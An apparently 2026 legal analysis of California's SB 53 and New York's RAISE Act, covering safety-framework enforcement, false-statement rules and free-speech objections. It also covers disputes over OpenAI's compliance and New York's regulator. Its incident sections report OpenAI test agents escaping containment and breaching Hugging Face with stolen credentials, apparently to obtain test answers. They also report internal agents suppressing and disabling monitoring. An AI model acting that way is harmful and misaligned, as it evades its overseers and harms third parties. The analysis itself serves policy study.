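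The rule against false statements seems best suited to a company that knows about a danger and denies it. The Assembly analysis compares SB 53's transparency reports with the history of the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. An AI developer could follow its framework and still do something similar if its tests revealed a danger and it told the public there was none.

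### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer's framework requires a laboratory trial before every release. The developer releases a model without one, and its transparency report describes the other tests but does not mention the trial. The developer has breached its duty to comply with the framework. Whether it has also broken the false-statement rule depends on the report. If the report includes the sentence "we followed our framework", that sentence is false. If the report only omits the trial, the state would have to argue that the list of other tests misled readers by appearing complete. To prove the breach of the duty to comply, the state would need the version of the framework in force on the release date and evidence that no trial took place, such as the laboratory's records or testimony from the staff who would have run it.

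Suppose the developer runs the required trial late, two weeks after release, and the model passes. The developer has still breached its duty to comply, though a court would probably treat the breach as minor. If the report published on release day claimed that all required tests were complete, that claim was false, even though the model later passed. The developer might rely on the exception if the testing team had wrongly told the report's author that the trial was finished. The state would need the time stamps of the test runs, the release approval, and the messages the author received before publication.

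Suppose another developer promises to seek "external expert input where appropriate", and before a risky release it has a one-hour call with a friendly consultant. Because the promise is so vague, the developer has probably complied with its framework. If it also describes the call accurately in public, neither the broken-promise rule nor the false-statement rule applies. If it instead announces that "independent experts rigorously assessed the model", the false-statement rule may apply. To prove a violation, the state would need the consultant's contract and notes, and evidence of what the consultant could examine.

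Suppose a developer announces, based on careful tests, that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Six months later, outside researchers connect the model to new software and show that it can. The developer followed its framework, so it has not breached the duty to comply. Its claim was false, but the exception should protect the developer. The case changes if investigators find an earlier internal test with the opposite result, or a memo warning that the tests were too easy. The exception would also not protect the developer if it repeated the claim after learning of the researchers' results. It is less clear whether leaving the old announcement on its website would count as repeating it.

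In three of these cases, the company holds the decisive evidence. The confident claim is a partial exception because outsiders can show that it was wrong, but the state would still need internal records to show that the developer should have known this.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

The vague promise in the third case was the easiest to keep and the hardest to enforce. The main objection to this mechanism is that developers have a reason to promise little if the state punishes only broken promises. ARI argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The Assembly analysis lends some support to this reading by describing the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

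OpenAI's California framework makes a firm, checkable promise that models within its scope will undergo a set of evaluations before deployment. But whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and recommendations from external experts inform the decision "as available and appropriate". It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to make a holistic judgment.

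Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 12 revisions in detail. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Some of the changes removed the very wording that an official could have checked:

| Developer and date | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation is at the company's discretion |
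| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | The company discusses how to improve the framework every six months | At least every twelve months |
| xAI, June 2026 | To release a system, it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | General criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin |

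The Microsoft change is small, but it is the clearest sign of a company promising less because of a law. Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California's law and the EU's Code both require a review once a year, so the company reduced its own promise to the legal minimum.

The other changes are weaker evidence against the state laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reworded their frameworks before California's law took effect, so companies were already loosening commitments without it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before 2026 and 72% afterwards, but with so few revisions, that difference is too small to mean much. Some of the documents are also voluntary policies rather than legal frameworks. When Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, it strengthened more commitments than it weakened (ten versus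 six), and Meta added 57 new ones that month. Zhu's exact figures may also be somewhat off, because AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

Defenders of the laws can point out that every framework must cover ten topics. A developer that leaves out thresholds or security altogether has not published a compliant framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for that alone. But a developer can cover every topic and still promise very little. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" may force developers to promise more.

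Another reply, from Anthropic, is that a developer cannot weaken its framework in secret because it has to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. But a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing what it revised, and Zhu's results suggest that publication is a weaker check than it sounds. For 64% of material changes in revisions that came with an explanation, a reader could not tell from the explanation that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the explanation did not even identify the general area of the change.

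xAI published no explanation of its June 2026 revision that Zhu could find. If the revised document is xAI's California framework and the changes were material in the legal sense, a justification was due by 30 July.

Readers can compare the old and new versions of a framework only if both remain available. Anthropic revised its legal framework three times between March and July 2026, changing some of its risk thresholds. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the company's portal, so a reader could not have used it to check a model released in April against that month's promises. The Attorney General could demand the old version, but California's law does not require a company to keep it public. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes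 one for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest.

Companies may also avoid vague frameworks because they will be compared with their rivals. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, others find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. Regulators can also compare frameworks to find gaps that need new rules, and investors can use them to assess a company's exposure. But comparison carries no penalty, and it works poorly if most companies loosen the same commitment.

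The objection seems right about the duty to comply. The false-statement rule partly addresses it, because a vague framework does not protect a company that exaggerates its precautions elsewhere. A developer can still avoid penalties under both rules by promising little and describing its modest precautions accurately. The public would then know how little the developer does, but the state could not use either rule to make it do more.

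### Federal law on deception and securities fraud

Both state laws leave a developer's other legal duties in place, and two older federal rules also punish companies for misleading claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, has treated broken privacy policies as deceptive since the late 1990s. American companies often had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could hold them to the promises they made in one. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material to their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone, so honest belief is generally no defence. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for first violating the general ban on deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that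 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

The state laws suit catastrophic risk better because their rule depends on the subject of the false claim and does not mention consumers. Under a law that depends on whether the claim affected purchases, a developer could argue that a false claim about a biological weapons test did not, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether the developer ran the test.

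Rule 10b-5, the main federal securities rule protecting investors, bans material false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. The plaintiff must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, which is a harder test than California's or New York's. But investors can sue for their own losses, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the state AI laws for failing to follow a framework or making a misleading statement about risk or compliance.

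Securities cases also suggest how courts may treat vague claims and opinions about safety. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its compliance procedures in general terms before regulators found serious failures. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. An AI developer could make the same argument about a sentence such as "we take catastrophic risk seriously". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a share offering can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By analogy, "we believe the model is safe" could be misleading if the company had not tested the model.

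### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a developer could argue that California and New York force it to publish its views on a disputed subject, the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The states would probably rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to add that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A list of the tests a company ran on its model, with the results, seems to be this kind of information.

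The Court later limited the doctrine in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The notices did not concern the centres' own services, and their subject was controversial.

Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that required companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. In the court's view, both laws pushed companies to express opinions on contentious questions about speech.

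A developer could call an assessment of catastrophic risk an opinion too. The states have a good answer, because the AI laws concern the hazards of a company's own product and what it does about them, while the social media laws concerned views about other people's speech. SB 53 also lets a company describe its own approach, even if it thinks the risk is small. Because the law sets no minimum standard, companies can easily satisfy it with vague promises, but it is also easier to defend in court. New York may have an easier time defending its law because its cases go to the Second Circuit, which has been fairly receptive to factual disclosure rules. In 2009, for example, it upheld New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts.

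The ban on false statements also raises a free speech problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that speech does not lose all protection merely because it is false. States have much more freedom to punish misleading commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court treated Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding whether such statements are commercial speech.

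A developer's claim that it completed a safety test resembles Nike's claims about its factories. A chief executive's prediction that AI will never threaten humanity is closer to political debate, so a court would probably protect it more strongly.

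## California's first disputes over OpenAI's compliance

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but based the case on laws much older than SB 53.

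### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The allegation rests on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's summary at the launch (2026), the framework says OpenAI will not release a model rated High in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place. High is the level below Critical, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity.

OpenAI did apply some safeguards against people misusing the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, automated monitoring for suspicious activity, and rerouting risky requests to a less capable model. Midas's complaint was about safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune, the framework requires these for models with high cybersecurity risk, and Midas found no sign that OpenAI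 had them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The two readings differ by one condition:

| | Midas's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the extra safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |
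| Did the release break the framework? | Yes, if the safeguards were missing | Only if the model also had long-range autonomy |
| What the state would have to prove | Which safeguards OpenAI had at release | The same, plus how autonomous the model was |

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, California courts can interpret unclear wording against whoever wrote it, and applying that approach here would favour Midas. But a framework is not a contract, and courts are often reluctant to penalise someone under an unclear rule. That reluctance makes less sense here, since OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release.

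OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model. If the statement only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI did nothing wrong, but if it changed the meaning, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. A court would probably want evidence from before the launch, such as drafts or earlier decisions, that OpenAI had always read the framework this way. If courts didn't require such evidence, any developer could escape a commitment by reinterpreting it on the day it released a model.

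OpenAI's other statements do not settle the matter. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, so it could argue that the High rating was a precaution and that it never owed the safeguards. But the same document describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards", and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the model "hits 'high'". The system card also says the model can take on "long-running tasks". That would give an investigator a reason to ask for the autonomy tests, though it does not prove long-range autonomy in the framework's sense.

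OpenAI had not yet published its separate California framework, which came out on 28 May. SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January, so if OpenAI had argued that the Preparedness Framework was purely voluntary, it would have needed to point to another one.

The Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over the release. SB 53 does not require him to answer a complaint like Midas's, so a developer and its critics can disagree about a framework indefinitely without anyone ruling on who is right.

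### The missing risk tiers

Midas made a simpler accusation in September. OpenAI's California framework says the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and place it in one of three tiers for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

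OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer California framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This suggests that OpenAI thinks testing under the older framework also satisfies the newer one. That reasoning may hold for cyber risk, since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess at all, according to Midas.

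OpenAI could instead argue that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. But SB 53 requires the transparency report for each new model to summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and it counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. So OpenAI either owed the public a summary of its loss-of-control assessment or broke its framework by not doing one. Unless OpenAI published the results somewhere else, Midas seems to have a strong case on this point.

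The Attorney General could seek up to $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier does. Unlike the February dispute, this one needs little investigation to start, because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI had to report the July attack to Cal OES only if it fitted one of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident:

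| Type of critical safety incident | What fits the attack | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | Nothing publicly known | No known access to weights and no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, which the Act names as a source of catastrophic risk | The harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
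| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, showing a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls | It is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI, and whether the catastrophic risk materially increased |

The fourth type comes closest. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so that exclusion probably would not apply. The Act counts only deception of the developer, however, and it is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Using stolen credentials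 deceives the company being attacked, and breaking out through a security hole is not necessarily deception. If records showed that the agents hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors, there would be a stronger case that they deceived OpenAI.

The state would then have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point to the scale of the attack, which involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI could answer that the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a test, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed only five customer datasets. The Act does not specify how large an increase in risk is material.

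Based on the public facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, and the state reached the same conclusion. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company also filed a report with Cal OES, because those reports are confidential.

A later disclosure may fit the Act's definition better. Boone reported that OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it.

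That deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later. According to the state, OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would probably have covered the July attack, even if nobody was hurt. It would not obviously cover an agent that switches off its own developer's monitoring, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

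### The state's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the state's suit in San Francisco on 16 November against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53.

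The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, yet tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped.

Removing safeguards is the weakest of these points. Testers often have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and the EU's Code requires companies to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. But a company that does this needs strong containment, so the missed warning signs matter more. If emails or alerts showed that staff saw the earlier escapes and continued testing, OpenAI would have difficulty calling the attack a surprise.

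Foreseeability could matter especially for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could object that its agents broke into particular companies' systems and did not harm the public. The state argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is at risk, and lists other targets, including a foreign government's health databases.

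The complaint also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but the state says it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80.

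Bonta wants court orders that make OpenAI change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

OpenAI first responded with a press statement, in which spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Neither point addresses the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Other companies' incidents could even help the state if they showed that the danger was well known by July.

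Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General, but the state says in its complaint that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" the investigation. The state served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over. For now, the dispute suggests that California's power to demand records may not produce them quickly when a company resists, though the lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain them.

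### Why the state relied on older laws

SB 53 provides only civil penalties when a developer violates its safety framework or makes a false statement, so a win under SB 53 alone would not have gotten Bonta the order he wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models.

SB 53's penalties are larger per violation, but courts may count many more violations under the older Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the total under the Unfair Competition Law would be only $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on many thousands of violations.

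Under the older laws, the state also does not have to establish which document OpenAI violated. In July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the escaped models seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. At that threshold, the framework requires further safeguards before development can continue. But OpenAI had published its California framework in May, so the state would have had to show that this document included the same promise. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading claims about voluntary policies as well as legally required ones, and the state does not have to prove that the claims concerned catastrophic risk.

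SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful" business practice, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. If the evidence showed that OpenAI had broken its California framework, Bonta could cite that violation in this case or seek separate penalties.

The lawsuit suggests that SB 53 is hard to use against a containment failure because it sets no minimum standard for containment. To punish the July attack under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise, made a false statement about catastrophic risk or missed a required report. Under the older laws, the state can argue directly that OpenAI ran dangerous tests carelessly.

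### Can private groups enforce the rules?

Private parties cannot seek SB 53's penalties, but they can use the Unfair Competition Law to ask for a court order or their money back. On 12 November, four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed a case under that law in the same San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI.

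The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want much more than compliance with safety frameworks. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they are asking the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously directing research into such systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

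The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter a threat to its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. A group that had paid staff to help people protect themselves from AI-driven attacks might therefore qualify.

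SB 53 would not help the plaintiffs much with their main request, because it does not ban building more capable models. The companies might cite it to argue that the Legislature chose disclosure over a ban. California courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something the Legislature has expressly permitted, but a law that regulates an activity does not necessarily permit every form of it. The companies may do better by arguing that a judge should leave such a large policy decision to the Legislature, especially with new AI bills on the way.

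A narrower suit would be a better test of whether private parties can enforce SB 53. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid for the service because OpenAI said it followed its safety framework could ask a court to make OpenAI assign the missing risk tiers. The subscriber could cite *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law that no longer allowed private suits. OpenAI would reply that the Legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. But SB 53 reserves only the civil penalties for him and, unlike California's consumer privacy law, does not expressly bar private suits under other laws based on its provisions. The subscriber seems to have the better argument, though it could be difficult to prove that the safety claim influenced the purchase.

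## New York's financial regulator as supervisor of AI developers

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to register with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Most of the Act copies California's SB 53, but New York gives supervision to a department that already oversees banks and insurers, makes developers pay for it, and lets officials write further rules. California's agencies have very little power to write such rules.

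The regulator is the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT, its new office, administers the Act and reports to the department's head, the superintendent.

Many summaries of the RAISE Act describe a version that will never take effect. Governor Hochul signed the first text in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would soon amend it, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Chapter 96 of 2026 then repealed that text and put a new Article 44-B into the General Business Law. The final law has neither the ban on deploying models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", described in JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, nor the yearly independent audit listed in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and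 $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier amounts. The easiest way to recognise an old summary is by the term "critical harm", which the final law replaced with "catastrophic risk".

### What New York adds to California's law

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the two states "minor but meaningful". The ones that matter most for supervision are these:

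| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule DIGIT agrees to |
| Sending those summaries to the Attorney General | The Act does not provide for it | DIGIT must consider it |
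| Fees for supervision | None in the Act | Large developers share the cost |
| Official list of large developers | None | DIGIT publishes one |
| Rules that add reporting duties | No power to make them | DIGIT may make them |

The disclosure statement contains little about safety. Section 1428, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer to give every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%, so such a developer might have no owners to name.

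Officials will know whom to contact when something goes wrong. The Act makes the contact people responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other authorities, but it does not expressly require them to answer.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A bank that runs a customer service chatbot on someone else's model therefore does not have to register. The Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Any popular chatbot meets that condition, but an unreleased model that a company trains and uses in San Francisco may not, unless staff in a New York office also use it.

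A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot delay its report by investigating internally for a month before reaching a conclusion. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but the two states define these incidents in the same words, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face attack to DIGIT either.

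DIGIT also continues to receive incident reports if federal reporting rules replace the state's. Both states allow this substitution, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains, but only New York requires developers to send it a copy of each federal incident report.

The fees should make DIGIT less dependent on the state budget. The department divides the full cost of administering the Act among the large developers "in pro rata shares", but the Act does not define the shares. If the work cost $6 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would owe $750,000. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company just above the $500 million threshold might owe very little. DIGIT will probably need a rule defining the shares.

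The public list may be surprisingly useful because, once it is out, anyone can ask why a particular developer is missing from it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. News reports have named likely ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but these are hard to confirm because developers often keep the amount of computing behind a model secret and private companies need not publish their revenue.

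### Registration or a licence?

Under the RAISE Act, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement sounds like a licence, and people who want stronger regulation might hope that DIGIT could refuse one to a company with an unsafe model.

Section 1428 gives DIGIT less power over AI developers than the same department has over the cryptocurrency companies it licenses. The department examines each cryptocurrency applicant's finances, experience and character, and it can turn the applicant down or revoke the licence later. Section 1428 only requires an AI developer to have filed its statement and paid its share. It lists no grounds on which DIGIT could reject a complete statement and gives DIGIT no power to suspend or cancel one. A developer that skipped a promised biology test last month could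 still register if it paid its share and gave its correct name, addresses, owners and contacts.

The Act is hard to read as a licensing law, even though the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could perhaps rely on that phrase to ask whether the developer had run every test in its framework, and treat a statement that left the answer blank as not filed. A developer would object that courts usually read a general phrase beside a specific list as covering similar things, and the list here is about identity and ownership. Even if DIGIT won that argument, it could only require an answer. The Act would give it no reason to refuse a statement in which the developer admitted skipping a test.

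A developer that does not register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The Attorney General might also ask a court to stop the developer from operating in New York under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, an older statute that allows injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law, but the developer could presumably end that case by registering.

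### What each enforcer can punish

DIGIT and the Attorney General have separate powers, and only the Attorney General can do anything about a broken safety framework:

| Violation | Who acts | Procedure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement, or false information left uncorrected | DIGIT | Notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Unpaid fees | DIGIT | Notice and a hearing | An amount equal to the fees owed |
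| Breaking the framework, failing to report an incident or send a required document, or breaking the false-statement rule | Attorney General | Lawsuit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both DIGIT and the Attorney General may be able to penalize a developer that doesn't file a disclosure statement. The developer must send the statement to DIGIT, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to "transmit" a required document. The Act also says that DIGIT's fines are in addition to any other penalty. If a court accepted this reading, refusing to register could cost a developer up to $1 million on top of the daily fine.

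New York's higher maximum for later violations could matter when a developer repeats a mistake. Suppose it releases three models without a laboratory trial that its framework requires. If each release counted as a violation, California's Attorney General could seek up to $3 million. In New York, the total could be $7 million, with $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the others. The Act does not settle whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court judgment. The developer would argue that it must, which would reduce the New York total to $3 million.

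New York's Attorney General can also rely on more general laws, as her Californian counterpart did with OpenAI. A new state law, the FAIR Business Act, lets her sue over unfair or abusive business conduct as well as deception (Orrick 2026). It also removes the state courts' rule that she could act only against conduct aimed at consumers or affecting the public at large. This second change would help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the immediate victim was another company.

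### Can the department examine or subpoena AI developers?

The department's examiners can review a bank's records and question its staff without evidence that the bank did anything wrong. California's law lacks this kind of routine check. But the RAISE Act does not mention examinations, subpoenas or tests of a model, so the department would have to find these powers in older laws.

The department's examination powers come mainly from the Banking Law and the Insurance Law and apply to the kinds of company those laws regulate. A developer does not need a banking or insurance licence to train a model, and it registers with DIGIT under a different statute, the General Business Law. Registration therefore does not seem to give the department's examiners access to a developer's offices.

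The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule, Part 500, also covers only companies that need a licence, registration or similar authorisation under the Banking Law, the Insurance Law or the Financial Services Law, according to the department's website. If an AI developer owned a licensed payments company, Part 500 would cover that company's customer records but probably not the separate systems where the developer stores its model weights.

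The department has a stronger claim to subpoena power. Under the Financial Services Law, the superintendent can investigate suspected misconduct under other laws he or she enforces, and can demand documents and testimony. The RAISE Act is arguably one of those laws, because DIGIT can fine developers over their disclosure statements. DIGIT must also hold a hearing before it fines anyone, and New York's general law on administrative procedure lets the official running the hearing issue subpoenas.

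If DIGIT suspected that a developer had left an owner out of its statement, it could probably demand the share register. A demand for the results of a biology test would be much harder to defend. The developer could argue that the test concerns its framework, that only the Attorney General can punish a developer for violating its framework, and that DIGIT is therefore investigating a matter outside its authority. No court has ruled on this because the Act is not yet in effect.

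In practice, DIGIT will probably have to work through the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas under the Executive Law before filing suit. The Act makes this easier than it is in California, because DIGIT may send both incident reports and summaries of internal risks to other authorities, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. An official who noticed that a summary contradicted the published framework would have clear legal authority to pass it on.

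### The rules DIGIT could write

Section 1429 may be the most important difference from California's law. Under it, DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would make AI development safer or more transparent. The examples in the New York State Senate's text include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

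A rule on reporting after incidents could require a final report on the cause, which neither New York nor California law currently requires. A rule on frameworks could be even more useful, because DIGIT could try to require the full text, which California officials can get only through an investigation. The Act expressly allows redactions only in the documents that developers publish. Developers would probably reply that their trade secrets also need protection from leaks at a state agency.

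Opponents could use the word "consider" to challenge DIGIT's power to make rules, though the sentence before it clearly authorises DIGIT to adopt them. A rule that set a minimum level of safety, or required developers to let officials test their models, would be far more vulnerable. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a smoking ban that a state health council had adopted on its own after the Legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on one. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. If DIGIT ordered yearly independent audits, a developer could cite *Boreali* and add that the Legislature had left such audits out of the final Act.

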